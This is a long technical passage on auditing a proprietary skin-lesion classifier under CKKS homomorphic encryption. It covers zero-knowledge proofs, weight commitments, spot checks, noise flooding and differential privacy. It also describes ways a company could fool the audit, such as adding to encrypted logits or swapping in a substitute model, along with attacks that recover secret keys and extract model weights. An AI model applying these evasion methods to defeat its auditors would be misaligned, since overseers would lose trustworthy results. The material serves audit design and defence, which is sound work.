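Homomorphic encryption hides the auditor's photographs from the company, but it doesn't show the auditor what the company did with them. Suppose the company wants its mole classifier to miss fewer cancers during the audit. It can run the real network and then add 0.5 to the encrypted "see a doctor" logit of every photograph. This takes one addition, the fastest operation in CKKS, and the company can do it without the key and without seeing the photographs. Every photograph whose margin was between −0.5 and 0 now gets the label "see a doctor". The auditor decrypts logits that look normal and reports a miss rate that is too low. An honest company could also run the wrong model by mistake, for example by converting an old file of weights.

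In *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) observe that virtually all homomorphic schemes and applications assume the server follows the protocol. Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang (2024) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* that a server could use low-quality weights on encrypted data without the client noticing.

To rely on the result, the auditor needs evidence for three claims:

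1. The company carried out the agreed computation correctly, with nothing added or left out.
2. The computation used the weights that the company had committed to beforehand.
3. Customers get their answers from the same weights.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a company could use the right weights but add 0.5 to a logit, or run the committed model correctly but sell a different one.

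### Committing to the weights

A commitment fixes a file without revealing it. The company feeds its weights $W$ and a long random number $r$ into a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes

$$c = H(W, r).$$

Nobody can feasibly find different weights that give the same string, so the company can't swap the model later and claim that nothing changed. The random number protects the weights. Without it, someone who suspected that the toy network's first layer had the weights 1, −3, 0.5 and 1 could hash them and compare the result with the string.

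The company should publish the commitment before the audit starts. The commitment should cover the weights, the layout of the layers, the polynomials that replace the activation functions, and the intervals on which those polynomials are accurate, because the encrypted network depends on all of them. A hash changes completely if a single weight changes from 0.5 to 0.5001, so merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer produces a new hash even though the network still computes the same function. The company would therefore have to commit to both the original and the converted version, and the auditor would need evidence that they match.

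By itself, a commitment shows nothing about what happened during the audit. The company could publish the hash of one model and run another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can connect the commitment to an output. It convinces the auditor that some weights with the published hash turn this input into this output, and reveals nothing else about them. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that does this for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and that the prover can send as a single message. Their procedure has four steps:

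1. The company converts the model into a list of equations that every correct run must satisfy.
2. It runs the model on the test inputs in the ordinary way.
3. For each input, it uses the weights and the intermediate values to produce a proof, which also contains the hash of the weights.
4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone can check that they are valid and contain the same hash.

ReLU, which returns the larger of $x$ and 0, shows what such equations look like. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express the fact that $c$ is the larger of $a$ and $b$ as

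$$(c-a)(c-b) = 0, \qquad c-a \ge 0, \qquad c-b \ge 0.$$

In the toy network, the first unit has the value −1, so $a = -1$ and $b = 0$. The right answer, $c = 0$, satisfies all three conditions. The wrong answer $c = -1$ satisfies the equation but makes $c - b$ negative. A proof can therefore cover the exact ReLU, which CKKS can't compute. The company knows all the values here and only has to show that they are right.

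Checking every equation individually would take too long and reveal the weights, so the company encodes all the values as polynomials, commits to the polynomials, and answers questions about them at a randomly chosen point. If even one equation is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than one million points, so if the point is chosen from $2^{128}$ possibilities, a false proof passes with a probability of less than $10^{-32}$.

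Proving takes far longer than running the model. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to prove a run of a small image classifier with 19,800 weights, but 2,781 seconds to prove a run in which a language model with 250,000 weights produced one token. The language model also needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking its proof took 2.69 seconds, so the company does nearly all of the work.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZKAudit, also covers training. The company commits to its training data, proves that training on those data produced the committed weights, and then proves the result of an audit function both sides have agreed on. For one training step of MobileNetV2 on one image, generating the proof took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. One of their datasets, with 15,557 photographs of skin showing 23 diseases,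 was close to the mole audit. Training in the fixed-point arithmetic that the proofs require gave 38.5% accuracy, compared with 39.0% in ordinary arithmetic.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that auditing 1,020 flower pictures, either for copyrighted images or for differences between demographic groups, would cost \$108 in computing time. A proof about the training data could also address the auditor's worry that the test photographs had leaked into it. But this would require comparing the secret photographs with the training data, so it is easiest once the photographs no longer need to be secret.

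Newer systems handle much larger models. In *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove a run of the image classifier VGG-16 in 12.6 seconds, about ten times as long as the run itself takes on a processor. They report an overhead of more than a thousandfold for general-purpose proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses the memory problem by proving each part of a language model's layers separately, with a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each part. In the *NanoZK* tests, the toolkit that South and colleagues used handled layers up to 512 numbers wide, with a proof of more than 14 megabytes, before running out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine.

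In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388.3 seconds for one inference with Llama 2 7B. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights. That is 15 to 24 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens. The system in *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, which an audit of a secret model would require. *Sable* also lists FlashProve, which does hide them and takes about as long per active weight. However, FlashProve was timed on a different kind of model and on a faster graphics processor than zkLLM had.

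| System | Model | Proving time per input | Hides the weights? | 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| South and colleagues | Image classifier, 19,800 weights | 3.1 s | Yes | 1.7 hours |
| South and colleagues | Language model, 250,000 weights | 2,781 s | Yes | 64 days |
| Qu and colleagues | VGG-16 | 12.6 s | Yes | 7 hours |
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 388.3 s | Yes | 9 days |
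| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 tokens | 15–24 s | No | 8.5–13 hours |

These systems can't simply replace encryption in the mole audit, because the company has to see an input to produce the proof. If the auditor sent its secret photographs to be proved, it would reveal the test. Proofs for public photographs wouldn't show which model was run on the secret ones either, since the company could use the committed weights for the public photographs and other weights for the encrypted ones.

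### Proofs of encrypted computation

Verifiable homomorphic encryption closes this gap by having the company prove that the ciphertext it returned is what the agreed program produces from the ciphertext it received. The company doesn't need to know what either ciphertext contains.

CKKS arithmetic makes proving an encrypted run much harder than proving an ordinary one. Most proof systems work with numbers modulo one large prime, whereas CKKS works with polynomials modulo a product of several primes. One polynomial can take 100 to 600 kilobytes, so the calculation on ciphertexts is far larger than the calculation on the numbers they encrypt.

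Rescaling causes further trouble because it rounds, and rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Take the earlier example, in which the company divided 3,378,751 by 1,000. Rounding down, it can supply the quotient 3,378 and the remainder 751, and the verifier can check that

$$3{,}378 \times 1{,}000 + 751 = 3{,}378{,}751.$$

But a quotient of 2,000 and a remainder of 1,378,751 satisfy the same equation, so the proof must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 999. With $N = 8{,}192$, a ciphertext has 16,384 coefficients, and every rescaling needs a range check for each one. Relinearization needs more range checks because it splits the coefficients into remainders for the separate primes.

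*Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements for CKKS. It builds on the same group's *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, which proved statements about CKKS's polynomials directly instead of imitating them with ordinary numbers. The approach needs a modified CKKS that runs about 20% slower. Its primes are chosen to give the verifier enough possible random challenges that a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

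The experiments used three small networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers, two outputs and $x^2$ as the activation function. One run classifies 4,096 examples at once.

| Units in the hidden layers | Ciphertext multiplications | Time for the range proofs, one thread |
|---|---:|---:|
| 32 and 16 | 48 | 1 min 24 s |
| 64 and 16 | 80 | 2 min 47 s |
| 128 and 64 | 192 | 5 min 54 s |

The earlier method would have needed at least 80 minutes for the largest network, on up to 48 threads. The company must also prove that it connected the operations in the right order, which adds about 160 megabytes to the proof. Cascudo and colleagues estimated this part from measurements of its components and have not yet built the complete verifier.

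The overhead is still large. The biggest network multiplies ciphertexts by 12,160 unencrypted weights and squares 192 ciphertexts, which would take roughly four seconds on one thread at the speeds that Boemer and colleagues measured for SEAL. The range proofs alone take about 80 times as long, although this is less than a tenth of a second per input when spread over 4,096 inputs.

These networks also square their values only twice, whereas a mole classifier would probably be deep enough to need bootstrapping. Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) have produced proofs of bootstrapping for TFHE, but their smaller proofs took much longer to make and check.

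The current CKKS system also does not hide a proprietary model from the verifier. Cascudo and colleagues expect standard techniques to add this protection, but leave it to future work. Riasi and colleagues made a similar choice. Their system combines proofs with a simpler, additive kind of homomorphic encryption, and it protects the client's data but not the server's model.

*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes making verification faster than local computation as an open challenge for encrypted data. This challenge matters less in an audit than in cloud computing, where the customer could run its own program instead of checking a proof. An auditor can't repeat the company's run because it doesn't have the weights.

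### Spot checks with known answers

Hidden checks like those in *SONNI* take much less computation, but here the auditor supplies them to test the company. The auditor picks 60 photographs that it doesn't mind revealing, encrypts them together with the secret ones, and compares their decrypted answers with the answers that the product on sale gives for them.

If a substitute model gives a different label on a fraction $p$ of photographs, the chance that $k$ random checks expose it is

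$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a substitute that differs on 5% of photographs, 60 checks give $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$, or about 95%. Smaller differences need more checks, roughly $3/p$ for the same 95% chance:

| Share of photographs with a different label | Chance that 60 checks catch it | Checks needed for 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The checks add almost no running time. In a ciphertext with 2,048 slots, the auditor could use 1,988 for secret photographs and 60 for checks.

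The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the checks at random from the kind of photograph on which the substitute differs from the real model. Suppose the test contains 300 cancers on dark skin, of which the real model misses 30, and a substitute catches 15 of those 30, halving the miss rate from 10% to 5%. The substitute differs on 5% of those 300 photographs, but on only 0.75% of all 2,000 in the test. Sixty checks drawn from the whole test would detect the substitute 36% of the time, while sixty drawn from the cancers on dark skin would detect it 95% of the time. The auditor therefore needs enough checks in every group that the audit will compare.

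It also assumes that the right model always matches its known answers, but converting the model to CKKS may change some of its outputs. If the conversion changes 0.3% of labels, an honest company has a 16% chance of at least one mismatch in 60 checks. Allowing one mismatch would nearly always clear an honest company, but it would lower the chance of catching the 5% substitute to 81%. The auditor would need 93 checks to raise that chance back to 95%.

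Comparing logits works much better when the product or the company supplies them. A retrained network will probably give noticeably different logits on almost every photograph, even where the label stays the same. A few checks would then be enough, as long as the differences are larger than the errors the two sides measured when comparing the converted model with the original. The trick of adding 0.5 to a logit would show up on the first check.

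Finally, the known answers must be correct, and the company must not be able to recognize the checks. If the auditor sends the check photographs to the product before the encrypted run, the company can log them and, in principle, design a substitute that agrees with the real model on just those photographs. The auditor should therefore query the product after the encrypted run, from ordinary customer accounts. A company that expects this could still temporarily switch the product to the substitute, which is one reason to publish a commitment first.

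Anchuri and colleagues check random parts of a single run. The company commits to every intermediate value with a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it. The verifier picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the company reveals only the values and weights along them. Proving that an entry belongs to a tree of a million entries takes 20 hashes. Committing to a run of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 megabytes.

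Checking only the chosen paths gives a weaker guarantee, since a cheater might alter something outside them. The method also depends on different models producing clearly different intermediate values. They did in tests on ResNet-18 and Llama 2 7B, and the attempts to fake those values failed. But each check reveals some weights, so an auditor who could make many checks would gradually learn the model. The tests also used unencrypted runs, so the method would need adapting before it could check a CKKS computation.

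### Connecting the audited model to the deployed one

Proofs of ordinary inference are more useful after the audit than during it. Customers of the mole classifier already send their photographs to the company unencrypted, so the company can prove that an answer came from the audited weights without learning anything new.

Proving every answer would be slow, so South and colleagues suggest giving the customer the answer at once and proving it later. The company only has to record the input, the output and the hash of the weights when it answers. Customers or auditors can then ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. If the company sends 2% of requests to another model that gives different answers, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers, and the company can't produce a valid proof for it. At the speed of Qu and colleagues' system, 150 proofs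 would take about half an hour.

A late proof establishes slightly less than an immediate one. It shows that the company has a model with the published hash that gives this answer to this photograph, but the company may have used something else when it first answered. This makes little difference if the answers match on many varied photographs. A company whose language model picks words at random would also have to record the random choices to make its answers reproducible.

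*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) instead presents Arc, a framework that gives each client a short cryptographic receipt tying a prediction to the model and training data behind it. Suppose a patient receives the label "harmless" in March and a cancer diagnosis in October. The patient can present the receipt and request an audit of the March prediction, and nobody can quietly substitute a newer model or cleaned-up training data. Arc runs the audit with secure multi-party computation, so the model and data stay hidden. Its protocol also identifies a party that sabotages the audit, which would help if a company refused to decrypt and blamed the auditor. Lycklama and colleagues report that their consistency checks are up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches.

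Secure hardware can also attest which program and weights a server is running, at the price of trusting the hardware.

All of these methods leave parts of the product unproved. The app may crop a photograph before passing it to the network, or refer patients at a margin of −0.2 instead of 0. A chatbot's answers also depend on hidden instructions, filters and tools that are not part of its weights. The company would have to include these parts in the commitment and the proof, or the auditor would have to test them separately. Every update to the weights produces a new hash, so earlier findings don't automatically apply to the updated model.

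A valid proof doesn't make the test a good one either. South and colleagues note that a company could train a model to do well on a particular evaluation and then honestly serve that model. ZKAudit also covers the training run, but it doesn't protect against manipulated training data. More generally, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that cryptographic certification protocols can rest on assumptions that fail in practice. An auditor should therefore keep testing the deployed product with fresh photographs, even when every proof is valid.

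## Releasing results without exposing the key, the tests or the weights

Once the auditor is satisfied that the right model ran, it has to tell other people what it found. The company may ask for the raw logits, to check the auditor's arithmetic or to see which cancers its model missed. The auditor shouldn't send them, because the company still has the ciphertexts they were decrypted from and can usually compute the auditor's secret key from the two together.

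### How raw logits give away the key

Li and Micciancio (2021) discovered this weakness in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. A CKKS ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ decrypts to $c_0 + c_1s = m + e$ modulo $q$, where $e$ is the encryption error. The company knows $c_0$ and $c_1$. If the auditor also sends it $m + e$, the key $s$ is the only unknown left:

$$s = c_1^{-1}\,(m + e - c_0) \pmod q.$$

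In the earlier example with whole numbers, $c_0$ was 13,581,755, $c_1$ was 12,345,678 and the decrypted value was 1,501. Subtracting $c_0$ from 1,501 gives 86,419,746 modulo 100,000,000. Dividing that by $c_1$ gives the secret key, 7.

An exact scheme removes the error $e$ during decryption. The same subtraction then gives $c_1s - e$, and finding $s$ from that requires solving the ring learning-with-errors problem. CKKS leaves $e$ in the answer, so subtracting from the raw published result gives $c_1s$ without the error that protects $s$. The company can recover the key without knowing anything about the photographs, and then decrypt all 2,000 of them.

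In practice, the auditor would send the numbers in the slots, and to recover the key the company would have to re-encode them as a polynomial and round the coefficients. Li and Micciancio tested this on four open-source libraries, HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, with parameters that should have given well over 256 bits of security. At most settings they recovered the key in every run, and each run took between a few seconds and a minute. Longer computations gave no significant protection. The rounding failed only for unusually large numbers or scales, and they describe a slower attack that should work in theory even then.

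If the company encrypts its model instead, the same attack can expose the weights. In the masked decryption described earlier, the auditor removed its mask and recovered 3,000 from a ciphertext with $c_0$ = 13,583,254 and the same $c_1$. Subtracting $c_0$ from 3,000 as before gives 86,419,746, so the auditor learns the company's key and can decrypt the whole model. The company must therefore add noise before it returns even a masked result.

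This problem also arises when several parties share a key. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that upload encrypted records to a cloud service, which returns only approved statistics to an investigator. The last digits of those statistics could reveal the key that decrypts every hospital's records, even if the statistics look harmless.

### A stronger definition of security

CKKS meets the usual standard for encryption, IND-CPA, under which an attacker can't tell which of two chosen messages a ciphertext contains. That standard doesn't let the attacker see any decrypted results. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger one, IND-CPA-D, which does. It takes the form of a game:

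1. A referee creates the keys and secretly picks a bit $b$, either 0 or 1.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages $(m_0, m_1)$ and receives an encryption of $m_b$ for each pair. It can also ask for computations on these ciphertexts.
3. The attacker can ask the referee to decrypt a ciphertext, but only if the exact answer would be the same for both values of $b$.
4. The attacker guesses $b$.

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. With an exact scheme, the attacker learns nothing from the third step that it couldn't have calculated itself. With CKKS, two inputs with the same exact answer can produce different errors. For example, $x^2 - y$ is 0 for both (0, 0) and (100, 10,000), but multiplying larger numbers produces a larger error.

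The definition covers an attacker who watches an honest computation, but not a company that tampers with ciphertexts. A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme* confirms that the library's CKKS implementation is not designed to resist such attacks.

Switching to an exact scheme does not fully solve the problem either. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) notes that two groups recovered keys from exact schemes in several mainstream libraries, although cryptographers had long considered such schemes immune. Exact schemes are safe only if decryption is exact, and practical parameters sometimes allow errors.

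### Adding noise before release

The main defence is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds random noise to the decrypted value, enough to hide the original error. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved that this achieves IND-CPA-D if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{24\,rN}\;2^{s/2}\,t.$$

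Here $t$ is the largest error the computation could produce, $r$ is the number of decryptions to be released, and $s$ is now the security level. Roughly, even an attacker with unlimited computing power gets an advantage of at most $2^{-s}$ from the released values. The table shows how many bits of precision this removes, beyond those already lost to the error, for $N = 32{,}768$.

| Security level $s$ | 1 release | 1,024 releases | 32,768 releases |
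|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| 64 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |

Suppose the parties want to release one encrypted count at level 64, and the error could be as large as $2^{20}$ units. The noise is then about $2^{62}$ units, so at a scale of $2^{40}$ the published count would be off by millions. If the scale were $2^{80}$ and the error stayed at $2^{20}$ units, the noise would be far smaller than one patient, but every level would use up twice as many digits of the modulus.

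A deep network makes this much harder, because $t$ has to cover the errors from every layer and every bootstrapping. The fastest bootstrapping described earlier is precise to only 7.4 bits, so losing another 42 bits would leave no precision. An auditor who tests such a network should keep the raw decryptions private instead of trying to make them safe to share.

Setting $t$ to the typical error instead of the largest possible one would allow much smaller noise. But *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can let an attacker recover the secret key. The errors of $n$ independent ciphertexts partly cancel when added, so the total error grows like $\sqrt{n}$, but adding the same ciphertext $n$ times makes the error grow like $n$ because nothing cancels.

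Suppose a ciphertext has an error of 1 and the company doubles it 20 times by adding it to itself. The error grows to 1,048,576, but an estimate that treats the errors in each addition as independent gives 1,024. Even if the auditor adds noise 100 times as large as the estimate, about 102,400, the company can divide the released number by 1,048,576, which shrinks the noise to about 0.1, and then remove it by rounding. The company then has the original decrypted value, including its error, and can solve for the key.

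Guo and colleagues carried out this attack on OpenFHE with 57 doublings and recovered the key from one released decryption in each of 100 trials. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds and finding the key took about a minute.

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) replied that the attacks misuse the library, because they run a different computation from the one used to estimate the noise. They proposed security definitions tied to a particular application, with noise chosen for the computation the parties have agreed on. This is reasonable when everyone runs that computation, but in an audit it makes the safety of the auditor's key depend on the company's honesty, unless the company proves that it ran the right program.

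Scaling the noise to the error measured in each ciphertext doesn't work either. PALISADE did this, and Li and colleagues tested it with the formula $x^2 - y$. The exact answer is 0 for both (0, 0) and (100, 10,000), but the decrypted results were typically about 0.00000002 for the first and 0.000003 for the second, so the amount of noise revealed which inputs were larger.

### Repeated releases

Noise also protects less if the key holder releases the same value repeatedly, because an attacker can average out the noise. Li and Micciancio suggested deriving the noise from the ciphertext, so that the same ciphertext always gets the same noise. Guo and colleagues got around this by requesting decryptions of the ciphertext multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each multiple gets different noise, so dividing each result by its multiplier gives a new estimate of the original value, and the attacker can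 average these estimates. Against HElib, this would take millions of decryptions, so a cap on releases would stop it.

*HE-OFT* (2026) gives a similar figure for a shared key. With ten key holders and noise eight times as large as the error in a fresh ciphertext, an attacker would need about 500,000 repetitions. This falls short of the proven standard, but an audit that releases a few dozen numbers stays far below the limit.

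The noise needed for a proof also grows with the square root of the number of releases, rather than in proportion to it as a simple analysis suggests. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) compares the two analyses. For 1,024 releases, the square-root analysis saves five bits of precision.

### What the libraries do now

By default, OpenFHE adds a small amount of noise to every CKKS decryption. According to OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, this noise is enough for at least 128 released decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and at least 10,000 in practical computations. Users can raise the guaranteed minimum to 2,048 by giving up two bits of precision. Neither setting provably achieves IND-CPA-D.

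OpenFHE offers a two-phase mode for users who need a security proof. The user first runs the computation to estimate the noise, then creates new keys and runs it again with noise flooding. Researchers don't always use this mode. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses the default mode for its demonstrations and explicitly does not claim IND-CPA-D security for them.

According to Guo and colleagues, SEAL doesn't allow users to share decrypted results. Lattigo, another open-source library, has a separate function, DecodePublic, that rounds results to a chosen precision. Users must apply it to every value they share with outsiders and choose a precision coarse enough to hide the error.

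### Releasing only labels or totals

Rounding is safe when the error can't change the rounded answer, because the recipient then learns only what an exact calculation would have given. Suppose the auditor rounds logits to three decimal places and the error is about 0.0000001. Each logit has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lying so close to a rounding boundary that the error could change the rounded value. But 2,000 photographs with two logits each give 4,000 logits, so one of them may well be that close and reveal a little about the error.

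Labels reveal much less than raw logits, because the CKKS error changes a label only when the two logits are nearly tied. One list of labels gives far too little information for the attack that works on raw logits.

Releasing only labels still doesn't guarantee safety, because a dishonest company could request them repeatedly. It could add a known constant to every encrypted margin, claim the first run failed, and see which labels changed. Each new list would halve the range of possible values for every margin. In principle, fewer than a hundred lists could reveal as much as the raw logits. Attacks that exploit the key holder's responses are called reaction attacks, and *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) presents one against CKKS. An auditor should therefore give the company no feedback on individual ciphertexts, including whether they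 decrypted properly.

Totals reveal even less, but the parties must check what else is in the ciphertext. Suppose four patients' results fill the first four of eight slots as (1, 0, 1, 1), where 1 means a missed cancer, and the other slots hold 0. The usual way to add them up uses rotations by one and two slots. The first slot then holds 3, the correct total, but the second holds 2, the total without the first patient. Anyone who sees both slots can tell that the model missed that patient's cancer. OpenFHE warns of this leak and leaves it to developers to fix. In CKKS, they do so by clearing the other slots with a mask, which uses one level.

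### Traces of the weights in returned ciphertexts

The company can similarly expose its weights when it returns encrypted logits to the auditor. If it multiplies $c_1$ = 12,345,678 by a weight of 3, it returns 37,037,034. The auditor created $c_1$, so it can divide the result by $c_1$ to find the weight without decrypting anything. In a weighted sum, each of the returned ciphertext's thousands of coefficients gives an equation for the same weights.

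This simple attack works only on a single linear layer whose input ciphertexts the auditor knows. In a deep network, activation functions and bootstrapping obscure the relation, but the error in the final ciphertext still depends on the weights. A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation beyond its result. Li and Micciancio point out that IND-CPA-D doesn't guarantee this, and according to the documentation of Poulpy, another homomorphic encryption library, users need additional techniques to achieve it.

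The company can add a fresh encryption of zero to the result, which changes the ciphertext completely but leaves the answer almost the same. It can also add enough noise to hide the old error and reduce the modulus as far as the answer allows. It should clear the unused slots too, because they can hold values calculated from the weights, such as the meaningless values that a convolution leaves at the edges of a picture.

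### What logits reveal about any model

Even with perfect encryption, a model's decrypted outputs can reveal information about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through ordinary API access for less than \$20. They also learned that the models' internal layers were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, respectively. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo too, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under \$2,000.

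The toy network shows why this works. Its last layer computes two logits from two hidden values. Suppose it had a third logit, "photograph too blurred", equal to the sum of the hidden values. For hidden values 0 and 2, the logits would be 1, 3 and 2. The third is the second minus the first, and this holds for every input, because two hidden values can't produce three independent logits. An auditor who noticed the pattern would know that the hidden layer has only two units.

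The same rule applies to a language model. Its logits are $\ell = Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden layer. In Llama 2 7B, $\ell$ has 32,000 entries but $h$ has only 4,096, so every logit vector lies in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Once the auditor has collected somewhat more than 4,096 logit vectors, it can measure the subspace's dimension and recover $W$ up to an unknown linear transformation $G$, since $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$. CKKS noise blurs this structure slightly but hides it only if the noise is large.

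Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct the logits from the limited information the API returned, and OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response. In an encrypted audit, the auditor receives the complete list of logits for every token. A test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would produce 200,000 lists, and a cap of 4,096 lists would allow only about 20 such answers. For multiple-choice questions, the company can clear all logits except those for the four permitted answers, which hides the width of the hidden layer.

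The same pattern can also help the auditor. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that the pattern identifies a model and can reveal when a provider has changed that model. If the product on sale reveals enough about its logits, the auditor could check whether they fit the pattern from the encrypted run.

The mole classifier has only two logits, so this method reveals nothing about its width. The auditor could still use the 2,000 answers to help train a copy. Only limiting the number of queries, or ensuring that nobody decrypts individual logits, reduces that risk.

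### A release procedure

For the mole audit, the parties could proceed as follows:

1. Before the run, they agree on the numbers that the auditor will publish and on how many runs to allow. The auditor creates a key for this audit only.
2. The company clears the unused slots, adds a fresh encryption of zero and noise, and returns the ciphertexts.
3. The auditor decrypts them on its own machine and sends no logits, labels or error reports back. If it needs another run, it encrypts the photographs again.
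4. The auditor counts the errors in each group. If the parties share the key, they compute these totals under encryption, clear the other slots, and flood the result with noise based on the largest possible error.
5. The auditor adds noise to protect the patients, rounds the counts, and merges or withholds groups that are too small.
6. If the company disputes the findings, the auditor reveals some photographs set aside for this purpose, and both sides run the original model on them without encryption.
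7. When the audit is over, the auditor destroys the key.

The fifth step is necessary because encryption stops protecting data once somebody decrypts the result, as Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*. Suppose the auditor reports that the model missed 30 of 300 cancers on dark skin. One patient then withdraws, and a repeat audit finds 29 of 299. Anyone who sees both results and knows who withdrew can tell that this patient had cancer and that the model missed it.

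Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about one person. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $V$,

$$P(M(D) \in V) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in V) + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with a patient's record as without it.

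Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1. The auditor can therefore protect it with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with scale $1/\varepsilon$. Each patient with cancer affects two counts, the number of cancers in their group and possibly the number missed. Giving each count $\varepsilon = 0.5$ makes the total 1. The noise then has a scale of 2 and stays within 6 of zero 95% of the time. One draw might give these results:

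| Group | True missed / total | True rate | Published missed / total | Published rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dark skin | 30 / 300 | 10.0% | 33 / 298 | 11.1% |
| Light skin | 28 / 700 | 4.0% | 26 / 703 | 3.7% |

The difference between the groups is still clear. Its standard error from sampling patients is about 1.9 percentage points, and the privacy noise raises it to 2.1. The auditor can round the noisy counts or calculate rates from them without weakening the privacy guarantee. The auditor should also publish the amount of noise so that readers can allow for it.

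If the parties share the key, someone has to add noise before decryption to protect the patients. The hospital could do this, since it already knows the records. Flooding adds separate noise to protect the key, so the parties need to check that they have enough of both.

For a group with only 20 cancers, an error of 6 would change the miss rate by 30 percentage points, so the auditor should merge that group with another or withhold its rate. Privacy loss also adds up across audits. If the same patients' photographs appear in four audits with $\varepsilon = 1$ each, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 4$, which allows a result to be up to 55 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. The auditor should set a limit on each patient's total $\varepsilon$ before the first audit and stop using a patient's photographs once that limit is reached.

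## Which audits encrypted inference can carry, and when secure hardware serves better

The mole audit is close to an ideal case for encrypted inference because the model is small, the auditor chooses the photographs in advance, and the result can wait a day. For many audits that involve a larger model, follow-up questions or inspection of the network's internals, an ordinary contract or a secure enclave works better.

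### Fixed tests and comparisons between groups

A fixed test needs only the model's answers, and the auditor can encrypt all the questions at once. Comparing error rates between groups works the same way but takes more photographs, since each group has to be large enough by itself. Suppose the classifier misses 7% of cancers on dark skin and 4% on light skin. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 95% confidence level, the auditor needs photographs of about 900 cancers from each group. The fully encrypted MobileNetV2, at 41 seconds per photograph, would process all 1,800 in about 20 hours.

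Access to the model's internals would probably add little to the audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They trained a second network to estimate that gap using 4 to 100 queries. The number of queries and the size of the second network mattered more than access to the classifier's hidden layers.

Access mattered much more in another of their experiments, where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to early hidden layers helped most in detecting these substitutions. A company could do the same under encryption by returning one photograph's logits in place of another's. Since the auditor sees no hidden layers, it must rely on hidden check photographs or proofs of the computation.

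### Altered inputs

An auditor may also want to know whether the classifier still works on blurred, dark or tilted photographs. If the auditor picks the alterations beforehand, this is just a larger fixed test. Running the encrypted MobileNetV2 on ten versions of 2,000 photographs would take more than nine days on one GPU.

Searching for the worst possible alteration takes longer because each step depends on the result of the last one. On one GPU, a 100-step search would take 68 minutes per photograph, or 94 days for all 2,000.

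Such a search can also find faults that exist only in the encrypted version. Kern and colleagues showed that even small alterations can push values outside the polynomials' intervals, so an altered photograph may fail under encryption but work in the product. The auditor can check by submitting the photograph to the product, but this reveals it to the company, so the check is practical only for a small sample.

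### Conversations and agents

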